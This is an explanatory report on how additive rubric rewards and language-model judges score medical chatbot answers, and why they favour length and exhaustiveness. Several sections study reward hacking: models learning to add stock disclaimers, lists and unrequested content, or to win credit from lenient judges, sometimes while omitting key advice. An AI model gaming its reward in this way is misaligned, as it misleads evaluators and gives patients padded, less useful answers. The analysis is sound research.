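# Length and Exhaustiveness in Medical Chatbot Answers Trained on Additive Rubric Rewards

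## How medical answers are graded and trained with point-scoring rubrics

Developers long tested medical chatbots, which are language models that answer health questions in conversation, with multiple-choice exam questions, where a program can check the one right option. A parent's question about a child's fever has no single right answer, because good replies can differ in what they cover and how much they leave out. Developers now often grade such replies against a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular conversation, each with a point value. The grade is roughly the share of the available points that the answer collects. It can also serve as a reward in training, so that the model learns to write answers that collect more points.

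Most criteria award points for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and the basic scoring formula doesn't deduct points for length. Longer, more exhaustive answers therefore start with an advantage, even if the extra material doesn't help the patient. The size of that advantage depends on the details of the grading.

### What a criterion looks like

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations. In one conversation, an emergency physician asks for current guidance on cardiac arrest in hospital. An answer earns 10 points for stating the correct depth of chest compressions, 9 for the standard dose of epinephrine, 7 for the right ventilation rate and 6 for mentioning waveform capnography, a form of monitoring that confirms the position of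 a breathing tube. Another criterion deducts 4 points if the answer omits capnography, so this penalty also favors answers with more content. Mentioning capnography therefore changes the score by 10 points.

Other criteria are much broader. When a patient asks whether a herbal energy supplement might interact with blood pressure medication, a reply earns 5 points for being effective as a whole, which means it agrees with medical consensus, is unlikely to cause harm, and isn't alarmist about seeing a doctor. It earns another 4 for asking the patient for more information where it matters. A reply that asks for unimportant details fails that criterion, so excess can lower the score here, at least.

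### Who writes the rubrics

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but training needs rubrics for many thousands of questions, and developers mostly let language models write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a medical question and a reference answer and had it draft a checklist. The model labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Their medical set covers about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 items each, and 13% of the items are pitfalls. One sample rubric, on the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severe acidosis, rewards the correct dose but also rewards writing out the steps of the calculation and including the patient's weight and blood values in the explanation.

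The Chinese developer Baichuan involved clinicians more closely in making its rubrics. Its technical report, *Baichuan-M2* (2025), describes a "rubrics generator", a model that writes a new rubric for each conversation. Medical experts first chose the dimensions to assess, including diagnostic accuracy, treatment, communication and ethics. A language model then drafted criteria, and clinicians selected those that suited each case and gave each one a whole-number weight from -10 to 10. Language models expanded this seed set, and Baichuan trained the generator on the larger collection. In a check on 100 cases, the generator's rubrics agreed with the experts' choices 92.7% of the time. That is a lenient measure, because a language model made the comparison and counted two criteria as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension, even if their specific requirements differed.

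Evidence is mixed on whether rubrics work better when physicians help write them. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model on each kind of rubric and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. It scored 35.9% after training on model-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 34.8% after training on rubrics written by physicians. In *ClinAlign* (2026), by contrast, rubrics that physicians had revised led to higher scores than the automatic drafts on both HealthBench measures reported (51.0 against 46.9, and 22.9 against 21.2). Both comparisons rely on a rubric benchmark, so neither can show which kind of rubric produces answers that patients find more useful.

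### How a judge marks an answer

Physicians cannot mark answers at the scale that training requires. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used about 12,500 medical questions, sampled 16 answers to each and went through the set five times, which comes to roughly a million answers in one training run. A second language model, the judge, does the marking instead. (Some papers call it a verifier.)

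The judge reads the conversation, the answer and the criterion, then returns a short explanation and a verdict of met or unmet, with no partial credit. The judging instructions that Lan and colleagues reproduce require an answer to satisfy every part of a compound criterion, but if a criterion lists examples after words like "such as", the answer need not include them all. For a criterion with negative points, "met" means that the fault is present. Judges can misapply this rule. Baichuan's developers found that theirs slipped into rating whether the answer was good or bad instead of whether the fault had occurred, so they wrote separate instructions for positive and negative criteria. The instructions that Lan and colleagues reproduce give "Is overly verbose" as an example of a negative criterion, so a rubric can penalize length directly if its author includes such an item.

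Mahmoud and colleagues tested how reliable the verdicts are by comparing several judge models with medical experts' labels. On a measure that averages performance on met and unmet criteria, with a maximum of 100, three leading models of early 2026 scored about 80, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 76. Expert labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians who marked the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Measured against the majority verdict of the three leading models, GPT-4o-mini erred more often toward leniency, wrongly crediting 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejecting 6.8%.

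### HealthBench and its variants

Much of the research on length in medical answers uses HealthBench for testing, training or both. HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries wrote. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), the median conversation has 11 criteria, and language models generated most of the conversations. The simulated users include both patients and clinicians.

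Each criterion belongs to one of five axes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, the documentation for a version of the benchmark in a UK government software collection, gives their shares:

| Axis | What its criteria check | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the answer covers what it should | 39% |
| Accuracy | Whether the content is correct and fits the evidence | 33% |
| Context awareness | Whether the answer responds to the situation and seeks missing information | 16% |
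| Communication quality | Whether the presentation is clear and the vocabulary suitable | 8% |
| Instruction following | Whether the answer does what the user asked, within the bounds of safety | 4% |

In HealthBench, completeness criteria outnumber communication-quality criteria by almost five to one. This ratio doesn't account for how many points each criterion carries, so it gives only a rough idea of what the score rewards. One of the benchmark's themes, with 360 conversations, concerns whether the answer's level of detail suits the user and the task.

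Three variants of HealthBench appear often in the literature. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for leading models. HealthBench Consensus covers 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, on which physicians strongly agreed. HealthBench Professional is a separate set of 525 cases, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as clinicians asking the model questions from their work.

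OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), published with a ChatGPT release, gives GPT-5.6 Sol raw scores of 52.1 out of 100 on HealthBench, 27.1 on Hard, 95.3 on Consensus and 56.6 on Professional. It also reports scores adjusted for answer length. Physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored 13 in the original HealthBench study. Scores from different judges are hard to compare. OpenAI's o3 scored 60 in that study but 50.5 when Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers to 250 of the conversations.

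### Two ways to turn marks into a score

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the HealthBench formula. For one conversation:

score = (points for wanted criteria met − points for faults committed) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

A perfect answer scores 1. Faults reduce the score's numerator but don't affect its denominator, so a bad answer can score below zero. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, equally weighted.

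Mahmoud and colleagues use a variant that also gives credit for faults the answer avoids:

score = (points for wanted criteria met + points for faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all points, ignoring minus signs)

This version always lies between 0 and 1. An invented rubric in the Inspect Evals documentation illustrates the difference. A woman with diabetes is afraid of starting insulin. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult a professional about dosing. It deducts 8 points for fabricated clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation. The positive points add up to 22, or 32 if the sizes of the deductions are added to them.

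| Answer | HealthBench formula | Variant with credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all four items, no faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covers all four, overly complex | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Leaves out the advice on dosing, no faults | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Covers all four, fabricates information | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Covers none of the four, no faults | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The variant gives almost a third of the marks to an answer with nothing useful in it, because that answer does nothing wrong. The ranking of the answers is the same in both columns, so the variant is no better than the HealthBench score at discouraging padding. This is true for any single question, because the variant equals the HealthBench score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. With this rubric, both formulas rank the overly complex answer that covers everything above the clear one that omits a single item.

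The choice of formula does change the level of the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same untrained model at 0.212 with the HealthBench formula and 0.474 with the variant, so a reader who compares papers has to know which formula each one used. The choice did not affect their training runs, because every criterion in their training data had a positive weight. Gunjal and colleagues likewise phrased pitfalls as things to get right ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns points for avoiding faults.

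### From a score to a training signal

Most of this work uses a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model in training writes several answers to the same question (16 in the experiments of Gunjal, Mahmoud and Lan and their colleagues), which differ because the model makes random choices as it writes. The judge marks each answer, and the formula turns the marks into a score. To calculate each answer's advantage, the training program subtracts the group's average from its score and usually divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. For example, if four answers score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are about -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The program then adjusts the model to make the wording of the best answer more likely and that of the worst less likely, limiting how much the model can change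 in one step. It repeats this process thousands of times with other questions.

Two features of this procedure matter for length. First, a criterion affects training on a question only if some of the 16 answers meet it and others miss it. Second, the whole answer shares one advantage, so if an answer scores higher than the others because of one extra warning, training reinforces every sentence in it, including those that earned no points.

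Dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor, so it also cancels the remaining difference between the two scoring formulas. Baichuan-M2's version of GRPO omits this division, so the size of the score gaps still affects how strongly the model learns.

Gunjal and colleagues brought rubric rewards to medical training in July 2025, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They tried an additive reward, which sums the weights of the criteria met, and an alternative in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall, so developers can train with rubrics without adding up points. The model trained on it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric.

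Baichuan-M2, a model with 32 billion parameters, followed within months. It first trained on single questions with rubrics, then on conversations with a simulated patient, where the rubric generator wrote new criteria as each conversation developed. The reward also included a small bonus for brevity, but only for answers that already scored well. The finished model scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, and only GPT-5 had scored higher at the time.

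Lan and colleagues trained on HealthBench itself, using 4,000 of its conversations and testing on the other 1,000. A higher score shows that the model has learned to meet this style of criteria on new questions, but it is weaker evidence that the answers improved in ways the criteria leave out.

### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user typically sees only the answer. "Length" can therefore refer to the answer, the reasoning or both together. The *Baichuan-M2* report observes that rubric-trained models tend to cover everything, which makes the reasoning take longer and gives the user more to read.

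OpenAI measures the length of the final response only. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on HealthBench average 1,514 characters, or about 250 English words. Mahmoud and colleagues also count characters, and their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produces no separate reasoning, so their figures describe text that a patient would see. Other studies count tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that proprietary models are up to five times more token-efficient than open-weight ones on medical tests. That finding is about how much computing a model uses, and a model that reasons at length can still give a patient a short answer.

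## Why points for each item covered make answers longer

During training, the model is given only the patient's question, not the rubric, and a judge compares the finished answer with the rubric's criteria. Each extra sentence is therefore another chance to match something the rubric's author wanted. Under additive scoring, a sentence that does so earns points, and most sentences that don't match anything don't lower the score.

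Much of the difficulty in scoring well is guessing which items will earn points. Before any rubric training, Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical criteria into the prompt of their 7-billion-parameter model. Its answers earned 75% of the available points, counting only criteria that all three reference judges accepted, compared with 25% when the prompt contained only the question. Given the criteria, the model could already write most of the content the rubrics rewarded.

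### What one more sentence is worth

Take the HealthBench formula, and let P be the sum of all positive points in the rubric. Suppose an extra sentence has a chance p of meeting a criterion worth w points that the answer would otherwise miss, and a chance q of committing a fault that costs v points. On average, the sentence changes the score by:

gain = (p × w − q × v) ÷ P

A sentence is worth including whenever p × w is larger than q × v, and if it bears on several criteria, their terms add up. Length doesn't appear in the formula, so filler that meets no criterion and contains no fault leaves the score unchanged. Answers get longer because covering more criteria earns more points and takes more words.

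Criteria are also all-or-nothing, which limits how many points an answer can lose for mistakes. If a rubric deducts points for "contains a false claim", an answer with one false claim loses no more points for a second. Similarly, a long answer may fail a criterion that asks for plain language, but it can lose those points only once.

### An invented example: calf pain after a long flight

A patient writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. This can be a sign of a blood clot in a deep vein, which is dangerous if part of it travels to the lungs. The rubric below and the two answers are invented.

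| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a medical assessment the same day | +10 | Met | Met |
| Names the signs of an emergency, such as breathlessness | +7 | Met | Met |
| Asks about risk factors for a clot | +5 | Unmet | Met |
| Mentions other causes, such as a muscle strain | +4 | Unmet | Met |
| Describes the ultrasound scan | +4 | Unmet | Met |
| Explains the blood test | +4 | Unmet | Met |
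| Mentions treatment with blood thinners | +4 | Unmet | Met |
| Gives advice for future flights | +4 | Unmet | Unmet |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Unmet |
| Makes a false claim | −6 | No | No |

The positive points add up to 45. The short answer earns 20 of them and scores 0.44, while the long answer earns 38 and scores 0.84. If the long answer also contained a false claim, it would still score 0.71.

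Now suppose the model adds a sentence about stretching on future flights. A 30% chance of earning a 4-point item raises the expected score by 0.3 × 4 ÷ 45, or 0.027. A 2% chance of triggering the 6-point deduction for a false claim lowers it by 0.003. Adding the sentence raises the expected score as long as the risk of a false claim is below 20%.

Under the same arithmetic, minor items can make up for a major one. An answer that meets every criterion except telling the patient to be seen that day scores 35 out of 45, or 0.78, far above the short answer, which gets the urgent part right. A more exhaustive rubric makes this worse. With ten more 4-point items, P would rise to 85, and the same-day advice would fall from 22% of the positive points to 12%.

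*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a related argument about what a model will learn first. An additive score gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while a reminder to drink water takes almost none. If both are worth the same number of points, maximizing the expected score gives no incentive to learn the harder one. Giving critical items more weight, as the invented rubric does, reduces this problem, but five 4-point items still outweigh one 10-point item. The argument is about what the score rewards, and it doesn't prove that training will lead a model to favor the easier items.

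### What added content earned in a test

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested the incentive directly. It took a small model's answers to 300 clinical questions, before any rubric training, edited each answer in several ways, and measured how much each edit changed an additive reward, on a scale where full marks are 100.

| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that nobody requested | +22.7 |
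| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer without changing its substance still moves the judge's score, and only the two largest figures are clearly bigger than that movement. An answer can omit its most important advice, name one extra item and still score higher. Recommending an unnecessary test usually loses no points because the rubrics rarely include a penalty for it.

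The edits differ in size, so the figures can't be read as points per sentence. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models, and had roughly 30 criteria per question, so a typical criterion was worth only 3 or 4 points out of 100. Naming a single item earned about twice that, perhaps because some criteria repeat others. The researchers tagged 11.3% of the medical criteria as duplicates. Rubrics written by physicians may give the key recommendation more weight.

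### What rubrics ask for

The incentive to write longer answers depends on how much of a rubric rewards content and how much rewards restraint. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 rubric items, from 500 questions in their training collection, by what the judge has to check, and did the same for HealthBench. The figures are shares of the total points.

| What the item checks | Example | Training rubrics | HealthBench |
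|---|---|---|---|
| A topic comes up | Discusses treatment options for a condition | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Several things appear | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| A specific statement appears | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| A safety disclaimer appears | Tells the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting | 8.4% | 18.6% |
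| Style and communication | Uses language that a layperson can understand | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based items** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| The content is correct | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Something is absent | Doesn't fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based items** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1% or so fits neither group. In the training rubrics, presence-based criteria have about ten times as many points as absence-based ones. In HealthBench, the ratio is a little over three to one, partly because its physicians wrote many criteria with negative points.

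The presence-based share somewhat overstates the pressure toward length because it includes style items, such as using plain words, which a long answer is no more likely to satisfy than a short one. Without them, the items that call for content still hold 79% of the points in the training rubrics and 67.5% in HealthBench. The boundaries between categories are also imprecise. One HealthBench item that the classifier filed under "several things appear" calls for an explanation that two groups of skin conditions share features, which is closer to a specific statement.

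Presence-based items can dominate a rubric even when its authors are careful. They write the criteria before the answer exists, often working from a reference answer, and can list the facts, warnings and steps that a good reply should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that there is no such list of the ways an answer can go wrong. It can be misleading, bloated, off the subject, overconfident or subtly false in countless ways, and the rubric author can't foresee which of these mistakes a particular model will make.

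In the calf-pain case, a rubric writer can easily think of "describes the ultrasound scan". Few would think to write "doesn't explain the history of compression stockings", because no one expects an answer to do so. A general item such as "is overly verbose" covers the unforeseen cases, but the judge has to decide how much is too much, and the deduction is fixed. Once an answer counts as verbose, further padding loses no more points, and it may satisfy enough extra items to outweigh the deduction.

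### How judges add to the pressure

So far the judge has marked every criterion correctly, but real judges make mistakes. Mistakes in the answer's favor raise p, the chance that a sentence earns its points. If a lenient judge raised the chance for the sentence about future flights from 30% to 50%, its average gain would rise from 0.027 to 0.044, even though the patient would read the same answer.

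Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. The cases came from four training runs, two in medicine and two in science. A language model described why each error happened, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. Mostly the answer meets one of two linked requirements, such as asking about risk factors without explaining why they matter.
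- **Implied content (34.6%).** The answer never states what the criterion requires, but the judge infers it from the context, or accepts a recommendation that lacks the reason the criterion asks for.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea in place of the right one, or checks only that the answer touches on the topic.

The weaker of the two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training.

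Such errors favor breadth over depth. If half an explanation can earn the same points as a whole one, a model scores higher by touching on ten subjects than by explaining five properly. This is an inference, and the editing test supports it only in part. In that test, naming a concrete item earned 7.3 points, but partly meeting a criterion earned little more than rewording did, and naming the general topic earned nothing. The test also used a different judge, and the shares above describe how errors divide up rather than how often each kind occurs.

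A lenient judge can also credit an answer for something it leaves out, so leniency can weaken the incentive to write longer answers as well as strengthen it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer gets the points even though it only mentions that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule.

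A test of how common this is used 1,000 answers that had earned a criterion. After a language model deleted everything that could justify the award, GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted and the required content was left in place, the judges credited it in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced awards more than deleting generic statements did, but much less than it should have. A model trained with such a judge has little reason to write the specific advice a patient needs, and can earn points with safe generalities that take almost no effort.

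Some evidence suggests that cheaper judges also favor length more directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares two models trained on the same rubrics, one with half the maximum answer length of the other. A judge from the same family as the training judge scored the shorter-answering model 2.8 points lower on coverage. A stronger judge from another family found a difference of 0.7 points on the same answers.

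### Lists, headings and stock disclaimers

A disclaimer is probably the easiest way to score points. "Consult a healthcare professional" suits almost any medical question, so the model can learn to add it everywhere without knowing anything about the case. Results from the strong-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues fit this account. Answers nearly tripled in length, and the share of points earned on disclaimer items rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. The share earned on items that require a specific statement rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

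The evidence on lists is more indirect. A list lets an answer name many items in a few words each, and naming an item earned points in the editing test. Scores on rubric items that require several things to appear rose by 18.1 points in training. Neither result shows whether a bulleted list earns more than the same content in prose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared adding material at the end of an answer with working the same material into the text. On the 35 medical questions where the two versions were close in length, the reward rose by 41.4 points when the material was added at the end and 40.3 when it was worked in. Tacking items on at the end therefore earns about as much reward as integrating them, and it takes less skill.

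The evidence is weakest for headings. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a model can satisfy style criteria with heavily formatted, wordy text, but the share of points earned on style items rose by only 5.7 percentage points in training, from a fairly high 54.2%. In RubricHub's medical rubrics, only 7.2% of criteria concern formatting. These figures don't show whether headings help a judge find each item or whether the model produces them simply because long answers need them.

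Mahmoud and colleagues also followed the same 500 questions through eight stages of training. Answers to a given question tended to be longer at the stages where they earned more presence-based points, with a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. For absence-based points, the correlation was practically zero. The researchers stress that this doesn't establish a cause. Length and coverage both rise during training, so they would be correlated even if something else made the answers longer. The editing test is better evidence of what affects the reward, because the researchers changed only the text.

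### What the training method contributes

A score affects the model only through the training method, which can strengthen or weaken the incentive. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so when answers to a question differ in only one item, a minor item affects training as much as a vital one. Suppose sixteen answers to the calf-pain question are equally good except that eight include the 4-point advice for future flights. Those eight get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if the eight answers had instead differed by including the 10-point advice to be seen that day.

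In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this effect in mathematics, where it gives extra weight to questions on which the scores hardly vary. With medical rubrics, it probably matters most once the model routinely includes the major items, because its answers then differ only in minor ones. Comparing answers within a group also makes training sensitive to the judge's errors. Fan and Yoon found that correcting a single mistaken award of points can turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative, so that training discourages an answer it would otherwise have reinforced.

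Liu, Chen and colleagues found a second bias, this one related to length. Standard GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each answer, so each token gets the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. If a 200-token answer and an 800-token answer both have an advantage of −1, training penalizes each token of the long answer only a quarter as much. This favors long answers among those that score below average, but short answers among those that score above average, because each token of a short answer is reinforced more strongly.

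Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. In tests on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers under ordinary GRPO kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO restrained that growth and made wrong answers much shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO's averaging.

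It's unclear how far this carries over to medical rubrics. The mathematics experiments reward a single right answer, and much of the text they measure is reasoning. In rubric training, long answers often score above average and short ones below. GRPO's averaging then pushes weakly toward the long answers and strongly away from the short ones. Theory alone doesn't show which effect dominates.

Other work suggests that the bias is modest. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) separate changes in length caused by the reward from those caused by the training formula. They argue that GRPO's length bias has little effect overall because above-average and below-average answers roughly balance out. GSPO, a related method that limits updates for whole answers at a time, steadily shortened answers under settings where GRPO lengthened them. But when they added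 harder mathematics problems to the training data, answers grew under GSPO too, so what the task rewards can evidently outweigh the formula's tendency to shorten answers.

Training methods differ in how they distribute the reward across tokens. GRPO in effect makes the tokens of a long answer share one reward, while the variant DAPO gives every token in the group equal weight (*λ-GRPO*, 2025). *Baichuan-M2* used a method close to Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant length rather than each answer's own length, yet its answers still tended to cover everything. Its developers didn't run a controlled comparison, but the result suggests that the pressure toward longer answers doesn't depend on GRPO's averaging and comes at least partly from the reward.

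Awarding points for each item covered doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that its original model's final answers averaged 683 tokens, compared with 425 after training with human-written rubrics and 364 after training with the paper's own reusable criteria. The scoring formula allows this because removing filler loses no points, so a wordy model can write shorter answers that cover more of the rubric. How much length the reward adds depends on how concisely the model wrote before training.

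### When a longer answer is a better one

Defenders of these rubrics can reply that physicians list the items for a reason. If an answer about calf pain leaves out breathlessness, a patient could die, while an unnecessary paragraph takes a minute to read. On this view, a model that learns to include more is learning what the physicians wanted, and the extra length is justified because it makes answers safer. The *Baichuan-M2* report criticizes redundancy but also says that medical answers need enough elaboration to be professional.

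Many of the individual items are worth adding. In the invented example, adding a question about risk factors improves the short answer because the patient's reply might change how urgent the problem looks. The warning signs are also worth including, even though most patients with a sore calf will never need them. Both additions could change what the patient does or how soon. The description of the ultrasound scan is harder to justify, because the patient has to go to the clinic first and the clinic will explain the scan. Yet the rubric gives almost as many points for describing the scan as for asking about risk factors.

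Having physicians write the criteria is a better reason to trust the individual items than to add up their points. A physician who lists ten worthwhile items hasn't necessarily said that an answer should contain all ten, or that four minor ones can make up for leaving out the most important one. Each criterion records a judgment about one item considered alone, but adding up the points assumes that an item's value doesn't depend on how much else the patient has to read.

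The editing test shows that the summed reward can rise for additions that another reader would cut. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had a judge check whether each answer contained only helpful material and avoided repetition. Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material to the medical answers raised the reward by 22.7 points and lowered the share that passed this check by 25 percentage points. Naming items without analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points and lowered the pass rate by 17 percentage points. Because the judge was a language model, these results don't show how patients would react.

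Whether those additions are a fault depends on who is asking. For ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, the same researchers treat breadth as the goal, and their alternative to additive scoring did slightly worse there than the plain sum. A clinician who asks for every plausible cause of a rare set of symptoms also needs breadth, because omitting one could lead to a missed diagnosis. A patient deciding whether to see a doctor tonight needs a different answer, even if the same facts apply.

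## How much health benchmarks pay for length, and how scores are corrected

The editing test measured how much an added passage raises the score of a single answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety and performance report published with the model, estimates the effect of length across whole benchmarks. On HealthBench, an extra 500 characters, or about 80 English words, adds almost 3 points out of 100. Leading models often differ by less than that, so a developer could move a model up the rankings by letting it write another paragraph. OpenAI therefore reports a score adjusted for length alongside the raw one.

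### How the adjustment works

OpenAI ran several of its models on the benchmarks at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes. It then fitted a straight line to the scores and answer lengths. The slope of that line is the charge for extra text:

adjusted score = raw score − charge × (average length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

HealthBench's length correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged, lowers the scores of longer answers and raises those of shorter ones. The size of the adjustment differs between versions of the benchmark.

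| Benchmark | Charge per extra 500 characters | Total charge at 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The choice of 2,000 characters affects the level of the scores but not the ranking, which depends on the slope. Using 3,000 instead would add 2.9 points to every model's Professional score.

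OpenAI adjusts scores for length because "unnecessarily long responses can be less useful to end users and clinicians". It accepts that a longer answer may be better when the extra information is valuable.

Varying one model's verbosity is closer to an experiment than comparing different models. Across models, length and score can rise together because more capable models also write more. When one model answers the same questions at a low and a high verbosity setting, its knowledge stays the same, so the setting must account for the difference in score.

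Verbosity runs still can't separate useful detail from padding. For the patient with calf pain, a higher setting might add the warning signs of a clot, a description of the ultrasound scan and a closing summary together. The slope gives the average points such a mixture earns, and the adjustment subtracts the same amount for 500 characters of warning signs as for 500 characters of summary. Some of the 2.99 points are therefore earned by content that patients need, but the fit can't show how many.

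The adjustment does raise the bar for what is worth including. Take the invented sentence about stretching on future flights, which had a 2% risk of triggering the deduction for a false claim. Under the raw formula, it was worth adding if it had more than a 3% chance of earning its 4 points. If the sentence is 100 characters long, the charge is 0.6 points, and it now needs a chance of about 10%. The models can't respond to this during the test, because OpenAI doesn't describe the charge in their prompts. (A developer could build a similar charge into the training reward, which would change what the model writes.)

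### How the adjustment changes a ranking

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. These are its HealthBench results and those of four earlier models, including a correction that OpenAI made to Astra's figures later that month:

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | −1.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
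| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | +1.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | +1.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | +0.4 | 55.8 |

GPT-5.5's answers are 313 characters over the 2,000-character mark, so the adjustment lowers its score by 1.9 points (313 ÷ 500 × 2.99). Astra's answers are 240 characters under the mark, so its score rises by 1.4 points. As a result, GPT-5.5 goes from leading Astra by 1.5 points to trailing it by 1.8. Terra has the highest raw score but drops into a tie for second place after the adjustment.

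Astra's lead holds even if the estimated slope is somewhat off. Astra would stay ahead of GPT-5.5 with any length penalty above about 1.4 points per 500 characters, and ahead of Terra with any penalty above about 1.7. The tie between Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol is much more sensitive to the penalty. At 2.5 points instead of 2.99, Terra would lead by half a point.

The largest reversal is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which compares eight models going back to GPT-5. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score, 64.2, but the lowest length-adjusted score, 50.9. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, and the adjustment may be too harsh at that length. However, GPT-5.1 also scored lower than GPT-5 on HealthBench Professional before any adjustment (48.0 against 51.0), despite writing over 1,200 characters more, so the adjustment probably isn't the only reason for its low rank.

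Over the several generations from GPT-5 to Astra, the raw HealthBench score fell from 63.1 to 56.9, but the length-adjusted score rose slightly, from 57.7 to 58.3. Answers shrank from 2,904 to 1,760 characters over the same period. On Professional, the adjusted score rose from 46.2 to 64.7. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models and recommends Professional for measuring further progress. If that's right, a difference of a point or so on HealthBench means little, with or without the adjustment.

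### How long the answers are

These are the average lengths, in characters, of answers from OpenAI's 2026 models to HealthBench's mixed questions and to the clinicians' requests in Professional:

| Model | HealthBench | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 2,775 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 3,618 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July version) | 1,764 | 3,228 |
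| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version, for ChatGPT) | 1,514 | 2,894 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 3,185 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,255 | 2,119 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 977 | 1,573 |

In English, Astra's average corresponds to about 290 words on HealthBench and 530 on Professional, compared with about 160 and 260 for GPT-6 Sol. Every model writes more for clinicians, usually by more than half. This may be because clinicians want more detail, or because Professional includes documentation tasks, where the answer can be a whole clinical note.

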